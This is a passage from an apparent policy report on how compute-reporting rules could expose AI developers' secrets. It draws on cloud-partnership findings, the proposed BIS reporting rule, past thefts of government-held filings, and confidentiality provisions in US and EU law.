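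The rule covered only foreign customers, so it would not have added to what Amazon or Microsoft record about American developers. It could have exposed, for example, a French developer renting chips from an American provider. A single report could have revealed that developer's plans to both a commercial competitor and a foreign government. Heim and colleagues would extend the checks to American developers at the same scale.

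Congress has since taken up a related bill, the Remote Access Security Act. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but do not clearly stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that providers have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export. The bill would let the government extend export controls to remote use that could seriously threaten national security. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, and it was still before Congress in late July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

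The bill covers access rather than record-keeping, but it would probably lead providers to keep records, because they can't tell whether a customer needs a licence without finding out who the customer is and, for some kinds of restriction, what the chips are for.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The United States has no know-your-customer scheme for compute in operation, so the best evidence of how cloud companies treat developers' secrets comes from business deals. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over contracts, internal analyses and senior managers' documents about three partnerships. Publicly reported investments were $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.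 FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

According to the staff, the partnerships gave cloud companies direct access to the specifications of cutting-edge models and to methods of developing, testing and deploying them. The staff define "specifications" as descriptions and requirements for a software product. Their example is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, so this access may be less sensitive than it sounds. The access to methods is a more serious concern. One cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model would be competitive. In the early stages of one deal, a provider listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the partners might share. At least one provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

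At least one partnership also let employees spend most of their time working on teams at the other company. One of the five companies described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property.

The financial information was just as detailed. At least one provider could see how many customers its partner's API had (an API is the service through which other companies' software uses a model), and it received weekly figures on revenue trends. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", and expected the knowledge to help it design better chips, networks and data centres than a competitor's. A regulator might ask for a similar forecast of future computing needs.

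The developers agreed to all this in return for money and cheap computing. A provider that had no stake in its customer, and was legally required only to log chip-hours, would not get to place an engineer in the customer's research team. The study therefore shows how much cloud companies value such information and what they do with it when a contract lets them have it, but it does not show that compliance records would leak.

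The staff also found that all three cloud companies run marketplaces where customers can choose between the provider's own AI models and other developers' models, and that the provider can see how much customers use each. At least one provider compared the use of its own models with that of the others and made business decisions based on the comparison. The staff note that this data can cover developers with no partnership with the provider, and Microsoft's catalogue held nearly 1,700 models in 2024. This is the nearest parallel to a compliance log, because the provider collects the data in the ordinary course of business and then uses it to compete.

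The published version is hard to interpret because the staff blacked out names and many details to protect trade secrets. "At least one" provider could mean one company out of three, and a reader can't tell whether several findings concern the same company. The staff also took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. According to Weber and Levesque's *Cloud service-AI partnerships*, all five commissioners voted to publish, but the two Republicans objected to the section on possible effects on competition, which they considered too speculative. That section includes the discussion of how providers might use sensitive information. One of the two, Andrew Ferguson, became the commission's chairman a few days later.

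The partnerships have also changed. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts. It kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and to its confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AI of roughly human ability, whichever came first. Within a week OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In November Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Anthropic now has contracts with all three cloud companies in the study. As developers spread their work across providers, more competitors see part of it, though each sees a smaller share.

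### Defences and their weaknesses

A provider can keep the staff who see customers' records apart from the staff who build its models. The FTC's evidence on such separation is indirect but not encouraging. One provider had said publicly that one team decided to invest in its partner and a separate team negotiated the partner's cloud spending. Internal documents suggested that several companies saw the investments and the cloud spending as linked, and one listed the cloud contract first among its reasons for the partnership. This doesn't show that customers' data reached the people building models. In a blog post published with the study, the FTC listed as an open question how providers share information between their AI, investment and cloud teams.

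Keeping customer information from a provider's AI developers is hardest among senior executives, who oversee both the cloud business and AI development. When chips are scarce, an executive has to decide how many go to customers and how many to the company's own models, which is difficult without knowing what customers and the company's developers want. One provider in the study noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity it had built for the partner or use it internally.

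The law could also forbid providers to use compliance records for anything but compliance. American telephone law has a similar rule, which Verizon broke. When a Verizon customer switched to a cable company, the cable company had to ask Verizon to transfer the phone number. Verizon used these requests to offer departing customers discounts and gift cards before the switch went through. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2008 that this was illegal, and a federal appeals court agreed the next year. The misuse was easy to prove because customers had received the offers. If a cloud company moved a product launch forward by three weeks after seeing a customer's records, there might be no evidence that the records were the reason.

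A purpose limit would also have to cover the information itself, whichever file it came from. Otherwise the provider could comply by restricting access to the compliance file and still get the same chip-hours from the billing file. Existing privacy law offers little help. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law protects personal data, but that such laws usually place fewer limits on data about companies.

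Developers could instead report directly to the regulator, as the 2023 order required American developers to do. The provider would then not see the purpose of a run, the developer's plans or its test results. Heim and colleagues would keep this arrangement and use providers as a check on it, and providers would report to the government only when there were reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. But a provider can't tell whether a developer's compute use contradicts what the developer reported unless it sees that report. Showing it the report would reveal the information that direct reporting was meant to hide. The provider could send the developer's total compute use to the regulator for comparison, but that would put more secrets in government files.

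An independent auditor could break this deadlock. The provider would send it the chip-hours, the developer would send it the declaration, and the regulator would learn only whether the two matched. But the auditor would then hold the secrets of every developer it checked, and AI companies would want to hire its staff, as METR's experience with Anthropic suggests. The provider would also still have its own copy of the logs.

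Heim and colleagues worry more about the opposite danger, that a provider and a developer with shared interests might file false reports together. An auditor would be more useful here. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, so no outside provider can contradict its reports. For such companies, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, perhaps as a condition of an operating licence. They also raise the possibility of using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships.

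Confidential computing encrypts the customer's code and data and runs them in a protected part of the chip that the provider can't read. This is a strong defence against a provider copying a model, but it hides almost nothing in the billing and power records. Egan and Heim point out that it also makes a customer's stated purpose hard for the provider to verify. In principle, the customer could use the same hardware to prove particular facts about its work, but Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in working data centres.

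A developer that trusts none of these protections can rent from a company that doesn't build models, such as CoreWeave, or build its own data centres. But moving is slow and expensive. The FTC staff note that Amazon and Google offer the AI chips they design only through their own clouds, and that software written for one kind of chip may need rewriting for another. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

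## Theft and misuse of records held by governments

A government can order a developer to report its chip-hours even if the developer builds its own data centres and so no longer reveals them to a cloud company. The United States did this once, through a survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a rule to make the reports routine, but the rule never took effect. The proposal is still the best American case to study because the Commerce Department set out who would have to report, what they would disclose and how they would submit it.

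### The reporting rule of September 2024

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies that it believed were building, or planning to build, the largest models. Its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, would have replaced the survey with an ongoing reporting requirement. A company would have had to notify BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster with fast internal links and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, or if it planned to do either within six months. At 40% utilisation, the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the training threshold in about 29 days. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

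Notices would have been due every quarter, each covering the next six months, so anyone with two consecutive notices could use the overlap to estimate when a run would start. Suppose a run is missing from a company's April notice, which covers the period up to 15 October, but appears in its July notice, which covers the period up to 15 January. Unless the company has changed its plans, the run will start between those two dates, even if neither notice gives a start date.

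After each notice, BIS would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would have had to cover planned training, safety test results, and the physical and digital security of the training process and the model's weights. Bullock (2024) pointed out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that BIS could also ask about any other topic. The security answers may be the most dangerous to leak, because a description of how a developer guards its weights could help someone steal them.

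BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited advice on how to collect and store it. Yet under its draft, companies would send the quarterly notices by email. These notices would be short but would still reveal that a run was planned. The detailed answers would go in a form that BIS would prescribe later. The draft contained no storage rules or deletion date.

A simple clerical error could expose confidential information in a company's comments on the rule. In its instructions for commenting, BIS told companies to begin the name of a confidential file with "BC", because it would post any file without a recognised prefix online. It also encouraged them to redact a paper copy and scan it, since a badly redacted digital file can leave the hidden text readable.

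### What the industry asked for

Two trade groups objected to sending the reports to BIS by email. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, warned against the common practice of encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a second message, because an intruder who can read the inbox gets both. It asked BIS to keep the reports in an isolated system with strict access controls and barriers to copying data out, and to collect only what national defence required. CCIA made similar requests in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* and asked BIS to specify its security measures in the rule. CCIA also wanted the rule to exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests, while SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether it would exempt them.

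Both groups had an obvious interest in a lighter rule. They asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and CCIA wanted 60 days to answer questions. BIS had estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 for each of 15 companies, and the groups considered that estimate far too low. Fewer reports would save companies money and leave less to steal, so it is hard to say how much of that request was about security. Their objection to email is more convincing because a secure portal would save the companies no work.

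The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby that wanted annual reports, said that preparing them would require the staff who run the computing infrastructure, those who build and test models, lawyers, and the business teams that forecast customers' computing needs. Such a report would combine facts that a company can normally keep in separate departments. According to Bullock, no leading developer that commented opposed mandatory reporting in principle, though Anthropic asked for secure handling and OpenAI wanted limits on how BIS could use the data.

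### What became of the rule

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, which halted the rulemaking and the companies' duty to submit safety test results, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The revoking order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), contains no instruction to destroy the survey answers companies had already submitted.

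Trump signed a narrower order on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026. It does not require companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), and an adviser who wanted a voluntary framework prevailed over officials who wanted a mandatory one.

BIS still receives some compute records through export controls, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 will bring it more. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. An H100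 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, compared with about 100,000 for the 2024 cluster rule. An applicant would presumably have to tell BIS about the site and its customers. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so other agencies may also want to see the records.

### Stolen filings and the trades that followed

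The documented thefts described below involve records that companies had to give to regulators, but none involves a compute report. The trade groups commented on the rule nine months after the survey, and none described a theft of the survey answers, though SIIA mentioned recent breaches of other government-held information. A theft of the answers would have been their best argument. Their silence is only weak evidence that the answers haven't been stolen, because the comments are two years old and a spy who had copied the answers would have kept it secret.

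The clearest commercial case is the theft of company filings from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Listed companies send it their results through a system called EDGAR. According to the SEC's complaint (2019), a Ukrainian hacker got past EDGAR's login controls in 2016 and passed unpublished results to traders, who made at least $4.1 million by trading ahead of at least 157 earnings releases between May and October.

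According to the Justice Department's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*, a company uploaded a file at 3:32 p.m. on 19 May 2016, and hackers copied it six minutes later. Between 3:42 and 3:59, a trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. At 4:02 the company announced that it expected record earnings, and over the next day the trader sold the shares for a profit of more than $270,000. These are prosecutors' allegations, although the SEC's *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020) records that two of the traders and a company one of them controlled later settled.

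The hackers took "test files", which companies could send in advance to check that EDGAR would accept the format. Some companies had put their real results in these files, so the SEC held secrets that it had never asked for and did not yet need.

The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 but learned only in August 2017 that it might have led to illegal trading, according to MeriTalk. The agency also had earlier security problems. In 2014, its inspector general could not locate some laptops that might have contained confidential information. Password Protected's *SEC IT Security Under Attack* (2016) describes a later inspection that found user accounts still active long after anyone had stopped using them. Nobody has linked either problem to the theft.

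A stolen compute report would be harder to turn into cash within half an hour than the records stolen from the SEC, unless the thief traded shares in a chip maker or a cloud company. A competitor would use the report more slowly, for example to time a product launch. The SEC traced its thieves largely through their suspicious trades, and a competitor using a report this way would leave no such record.

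### Intrusions by foreign states

Foreign intelligence services have repeatedly broken into the two departments most involved in American chip controls. In October 2006, the Washington Post reported that hackers working through Chinese servers had forced BIS to replace hundreds of computers. The Commerce Department said at the time that it had no evidence that data had been lost. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds, a network-management program, and used it to break into several agencies, including Commerce and the Treasury.

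In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that AI companies notify it of their training plans by email. The closest precedent for the theft of such notices is a break-in that became public fourteen months earlier. In mid-2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organisations. One of the mailboxes belonged to Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, whose department was then tightening controls on chip sales to China.

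In December 2024, the Treasury told Congress that a Chinese state-sponsored group had accessed its workstations through BeyondTrust, a company that provided it with remote technical support. China denied involvement. Press reports said the targets included the office that reviews foreign investment, which receives confidential details from companies about their technology and owners. The supplier's defences mattered more than the Treasury's own, and any agency that stores compute reports will also depend on its suppliers' security.

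The public accounts of these intrusions show that the hackers gained access, but rarely what they did with it. None documents a foreign company receiving an American competitor's secrets. A state may prefer to use such material in its own planning, where outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

A breach can also leave a regulator with less information about the companies it supervises, which Sastry and colleagues feared would happen with AI developers. In early 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, found that intruders had been reading its officials' email since 2023, including messages about banks' financial condition. It did not name the attackers when it announced the breach. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and other banks then cut back on what they sent the agency electronically.

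### Central files and cheaper attacks

The alleged EDGAR hacker had earlier faced charges over break-ins at three newswires, which hold press releases for hundreds of companies before publication. In both alleged schemes he targeted systems that held many companies' secrets, so he did not have to break into each company separately.

A regulator that holds many developers' records can be worth attacking even when no single developer is. As a made-up example, suppose each of 15 developers has records worth $2 million to a rival, and breaking into any well-guarded network costs $5 million. The rival would lose $3 million by attacking one developer, but would gain $25 million by attacking a regulator that holds all 15 sets of records. For the rival to lose $3 million on that attack too, breaking into the regulator's network would have to cost $33 million, more than six times as much as before.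 Developers can't raise that cost by spending more on their own security.

AI is making intrusions cheaper. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest simulated company network it had built, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because the developer's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

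The result doesn't show how much it would cost to break into BIS, where security staff would presumably be watching. But it undermines the assumption that attacking a well-built network takes a skilled team and months of work, a requirement that until recently limited how many groups could try. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, although a government agency with old software and slow purchasing rules may take longer than an AI company.

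If a break-in in the example cost $1 million instead of $5 million, attacking the developers one by one would also become profitable. The central file would still be the better target, but keeping records out of it would no longer be enough to protect them.

### Insiders and new employers

Officials and contractors with authorized access to government records can steal them without hacking. A contractor at the Internal Revenue Service copied the tax records of thousands of wealthy Americans and gave them to journalists, and a court sentenced him to five years in prison in January 2024. According to prosecutors, he worded his database searches broadly to hide what he was looking for and avoided the systems that flag large downloads. He was trying to inform the public, but the same methods would work for someone with a commercial motive.

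The best documented case of a former official obtaining a regulator's secrets in a new job comes from banking. In 2014, an examiner left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for Goldman Sachs. A former colleague still at the New York Fed sent him confidential documents, some of them about a bank he had once examined and Goldman was now advising. The New York Fed had forbidden him to take pay from that bank until February 2015, but Goldman assigned him to work for it anyway. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator and later $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. The parallel with AI companies is imperfect because the leak helped Goldman serve a client rather than beat a competitor.

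Similar moves already happen in AI. The first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which had tested unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, joined Anthropic in 2025. The move was public and lawful, and nothing about it suggests a leak. But few people can judge a frontier training run, and the companies that report to a regulator are the most likely to hire its staff.

Someone who has read 15 companies' plans will find it hard to forget that one competitor is building three clusters and another has cancelled a training run. They may act on this knowledge without meaning to, and it would be very difficult to prove that they had.

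### Keeping the records safe

The most dependable defence is to collect less. The companies that put real results in their EDGAR test files could have used invented ones, which would have left nothing to trade on. BIS could ask only for the order of magnitude of a planned run's size. A leaked report that put a run between 10^26 and 10^27 operations would tell a rival about as much as an outsider could already work out. However, a rough figure would be little use for checking a developer's report against a cloud company's logs. The timing of the run would also still be worth stealing. BIS could ask for notice only a few weeks before a run, but it would then have less time to act on the report.

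Outside scrutiny also conflicts with minimisation. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommended a larger role in the reporting process for independent evaluators, civil society groups and other public bodies, as well as a voluntary route for company staff to report concerns. These people might well notice things that BIS would miss, but each one who saw a company's report would be another possible source of a leak.

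SIIA suggested storing the records in an isolated system, possibly modelled on a portal that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs for software makers. But a portal is not enough by itself. In January 2024, an intruder got into a different CISA system, to which chemical plants had submitted their security plans and assessments of their weak points. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data. It had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach, which may have protected them.

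Isolation also protects a report only while it stays in the system. An analyst has to brief a superior, who may have questions for another department, and the main points soon end up in email, which is what the hackers of 2023 read. To prevent this, an agency would have to make officials read and discuss the reports inside the protected system, which would slow them down.

Deleting records on a set date limits how much a thief can take at once. Fifteen companies reporting every quarter would produce 60 notices a year, so after five years BIS would hold 300. If it deleted each notice after a year, it would never hold many more than 60. The oldest notices are worth the least to a competitor, but a foreign state could use a long series to see how fast each company had grown and how often its plans had slipped. American agencies need the National Archives to approve a schedule before they destroy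 records, so BIS would have to get that approval in advance. Deletion would not have helped the company whose EDGAR file the hackers allegedly copied after six minutes, because they were already inside the system and watching for new filings.

Access logs can expose both hackers and dishonest staff, but only if they are detailed enough and someone reads them. The State Department discovered the 2023 email intrusion because it had paid Microsoft for more detailed logs than the standard ones. The Commerce Department learned of it from Microsoft. The tax contractor case shows that an insider who knows what triggers an alarm can avoid it. Even if a log works perfectly, a competitor that has already learned a launch date can still use it.

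A regulator could avoid building a central file by reading the records at each company's premises and taking away only its conclusions. Four visits a year to each of 15 companies would total 60, which a small team could manage. A thief would then have to attack the companies separately, and a breach at the regulator would expose little beyond the inspectors' notes. But each company would see which records the inspectors asked for and could infer what they suspected. It could also alter a file between visits unless the regulator kept a hash commitment, a short fingerprint of the file that makes later changes detectable without revealing the contents. Officials also could not compare companies' records side by side, which is one of the main reasons to collect them.

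None of this deals with what officials remember, so the remaining defence is to limit where they can work next. American conflict-of-interest law mainly restricts former officials from lobbying their old agency for a new employer, and generally leaves them free to take the job. After a one-year ban on joining any AI developer, the plans in a six-month notice would be out of date, but an official's knowledge of how a company trains or guards its models would still be useful. The regulator would probably have to pay people during that year. It would also find recruitment harder, since many of the engineers able to check a compute report's accuracy would expect to return to the industry.

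## Confidentiality law, permitted disclosure and the cost of secrecy

A regulator can also pass on a compute report legally. A journalist can request it under public-records law, a court can demand it as evidence, and other agencies, legislators and allied governments can ask for copies. Lawmakers have tried to protect commercial secrets from these kinds of disclosure, but all of their rules have exceptions. Officials can also use strong secrecy rules to withhold facts that the public has good reason to want, as may be the case with the EU's database of data centres.

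### American promises of secrecy

The 2024 reporting rule was based on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information about industries that matter to defence. Section 705(d) forbids officials to disclose information that a company has asked them to keep confidential. A wilful violation can bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. However, the President may release the information after finding that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". This exception could be broad, because the Act's definition of national defence includes energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Section 705(d) doesn't require officials to warn the company before releasing its information.

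The export licence applications that BIS still receives come under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act keeps them from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest.

The Trade Secrets Act reinforces both laws by making it a crime for a federal official to reveal a company's confidential business information. An official who does so can be imprisoned for up to a year and loses their job. But the Act only forbids disclosure that is "not authorized by law", so Congress can remove the protection by passing another statute. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that a company can't sue under the Act, though it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing a record unlawfully.

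Anyone, including a competitor or a foreign citizen, can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For 45 years, courts mostly asked whether releasing a record would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual shops received from the food-stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is required. Most leading developers would pass this test easily, since they already keep private how much compute they use for their models.

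Harm is partly relevant again because a 2016 amendment, which came too late for the newspaper's request, lets agencies withhold a record only if they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that, for commercial records, the relevant harm is to the company's commercial or financial interests. Government lawyers have argued that agencies needn't show harm because the Trade Secrets Act already forbids releasing almost everything the exemption covers. If courts accept that argument, agencies will usually be able to withhold a developer's commercial records simply because the developer customarily keeps them secret.

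A promise of secrecy can also cost the government money. Monsanto, a chemical company, submitted research data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law guaranteed that the agency would keep trade secrets in such data confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated the data as property and held that disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking, for which the Constitution requires compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted before or after that period, when the law gave no guarantee. The company could not block disclosure, but it could seek payment afterwards.

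A compute rule that promised confidentiality would therefore give developers a claim to compensation if the government later published their reports. A rule that warned them of possible disclosure might not, although Monsanto had at least received permission to sell pesticides in return for its data. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Court said that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit that the government can trade for property, and a developer compelled to report a training run could use that reasoning to seek compensation. Compensation would do little to stop a rival from using information it had already read in the report.

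### Courts, other agencies, Congress and allies

If a developer challenged a penalty in court, its compute records could become evidence. Federal judges can order the parties to keep trade secrets confidential, and often let only outside lawyers read them, so that nobody who makes business decisions for a competitor sees the file. This protection weakens at trial, because the public has a right to follow the case and to read many court records.

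Confidentiality protection can also fail through carelessness. In 2023 the FTC tried to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision. Someone redacted a Sony document in the case with a marker pen, and reporters could read the development costs of Sony's games through the ink on the scanned copy. BIS recommended the same redaction method a year later. Later in the case, Microsoft's plans for unreleased Xbox consoles appeared on the court's website. According to the judge, Microsoft had included them in the material it supplied. Both times, secrets reached competitors through a lawful proceeding that had confidentiality rules.

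Federal agencies may generally share information they have collected from companies with each other unless a law forbids it. The Paperwork Reduction Act applies the collecting agency's secrecy rules and penalties to staff at the receiving agency. This deters deliberate disclosure, but the receiving agency's computers may be easier to break into.

Congress has wider access. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress. In 1976, a federal appeals court refused to stop the FTC from giving an oil company's trade secrets to a House subcommittee, presuming that committees would handle them responsibly. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee can demand export-control records, and the full committee may then disclose confidential material from them if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest. The Constitution also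 protects members of Congress from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in a debate or hearing. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record.

An agency needs legal authority to share trade secrets with a foreign government, and American law can't punish that government's officials if they pass the secrets on. Under a 2012 law, the Food and Drug Administration may share trade secrets from drug inspections with a foreign government only if it has certified that the government can protect them and the two have a written agreement. A compute monitoring rule would need similar terms, especially for sharing with an ally that has its own AI industry.

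### Encrypted work and the Constitution

The Constitution may also limit what the government can demand. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, considers what would happen if a regulator made cloud companies look inside customers' encrypted work, for example to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing and let customers hold their own encryption keys, so a provider might have to build a way around its own protections. Lu argues that forcing it to write such a tool would violate the First Amendment, because code is a form of expression and the government generally can't compel speech.

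The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government, applies to a cloud company only if the company acts as the government's agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a case about images of child abuse, an appeals court found that Google was not a government agent, because the law required it to report any such images it found but not to search for them. Lu thinks the know-your-customer rule proposed in 2024 would survive a Fourth Amendment challenge for the same reason. A rule that made providers scan their customers' work would be much more vulnerable.

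No court has settled whether customers can reasonably expect encrypted data in the cloud to stay private, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption can't create such an expectation. Even if Lu is right, the argument applies to the contents of a training run, not its size. Lu accepts that the government can probably require objective figures such as processing power and training time, and a rival could use these to estimate what the run cost.

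The search rules could lead more people to see a customer's data. Judging by the child-abuse cases, if software flags a run and no employee checks it, some appeals courts would probably require officials to get a warrant before they examine the underlying data. Other courts have been more lenient. In case a warrant would otherwise be needed, a provider would have its own staff review the run first, and the provider may compete with the customer.

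### The European AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including the European Commission and national authorities, to protect trade secrets, source code and national security. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and must delete it once they no longer need it.

Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply these duties to information from developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The developers must document the compute, time and energy used in training and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that such models pose a "systemic risk", and the Commission has to publish a list of them. Competitors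 could infer that a listed model probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but they would learn very little from this because the threshold is half the estimate for GPT-4.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through its API or inspect its source code, and appoint outside experts to help. Article 78 therefore now has to protect source code as well as documents. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can challenge a decision in court, but it could be fined for refusing a request because it distrusts the Commission's security.

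Article 78 does not protect trade secrets where EU law allows people to reveal them, for example to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may still exchange information and warnings, and companies must still give evidence in criminal cases. The Commission and national governments may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that guarantees adequate secrecy. The article sets no penalty for officials who break it, which leaves punishment to national law and the EU's staff rules.

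### When the developer holds the pen

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets large AI developers initially decide what to redact from the safety frameworks they must publish. They may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not provide for routine comparison of the two versions.

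Reports of serious safety incidents go to the state's emergency office and are exempt from public-records requests. The office may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, a developer could redact the public copy of its safety plan, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Legislators later rewrote much of the Act to resemble California's law. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. The New York and California laws deal mainly with safety plans and incidents rather than chips, but a compute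 rule could also allow redactions in public copies while giving regulators fuller ones.

### Which facts should go to whom

These laws mostly protect whole categories of information. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers individually the facts that a developer could share before a large training run. The paper starts from a promise that sixteen AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how they manage risk, unless openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promised to share what they withheld with "trusted actors", such as their home governments.

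| Fact | Main worry | Belfield's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Competitors could change their launch plans | Weigh this against giving schools, job centres and others time to prepare |
| Expected compute | Hints at cost and performance | Weigh this against better forecasts of risk and emissions |
| Training data | Competitors could copy good sources | Weigh this against knowing whether the model might, for example, help with biological weapons |
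| Location, owner, power source and capacity of the cluster | Reveals costs and may attract attacks | Weigh the costs and benefits; tell only trusted actors where publication adds risk |
| Security measures | Could help attackers | Tell the public only that security is sufficient; give the home government details |
| Evaluators, and their time and resources | Very little | Probably safe to publish |

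The answers are firmest for the last two rows. For dates and compute, which would matter most to a competitor, Belfield leaves the decision to a weighing of advantages and disadvantages but does not say who should do the weighing. On location, Belfield argues that secrecy is becoming less useful. A one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training frontier models, so its purpose will be obvious, and its power supply is often visible in satellite images.

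Belfield also points out that publishing a fact, or giving it to a government, shouldn't raise the antitrust problems that private sharing among a few competitors does. Full publication gives every competitor the same information, whereas a leak may help only one.

### The European database of data centres

The EU already collects detailed records on individual data centres, though for environmental reasons rather than to monitor AI. Under a 2024 regulation, any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report its energy use, water use and other figures. At the rate in the earlier example, 500 kilowatts would power about 400 H100s. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) gives the first deadline as 15 September 2024, with later reports due each May.

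The Commission can see every report, and each national government can see those from its own territory, but the public sees only national and EU totals. Article 5(5) of the regulation requires the Commission and governments to keep all information about individual sites confidential. It also states in advance that this information affects the operators' commercial interests, which is a ground for refusing requests from the public to see it.

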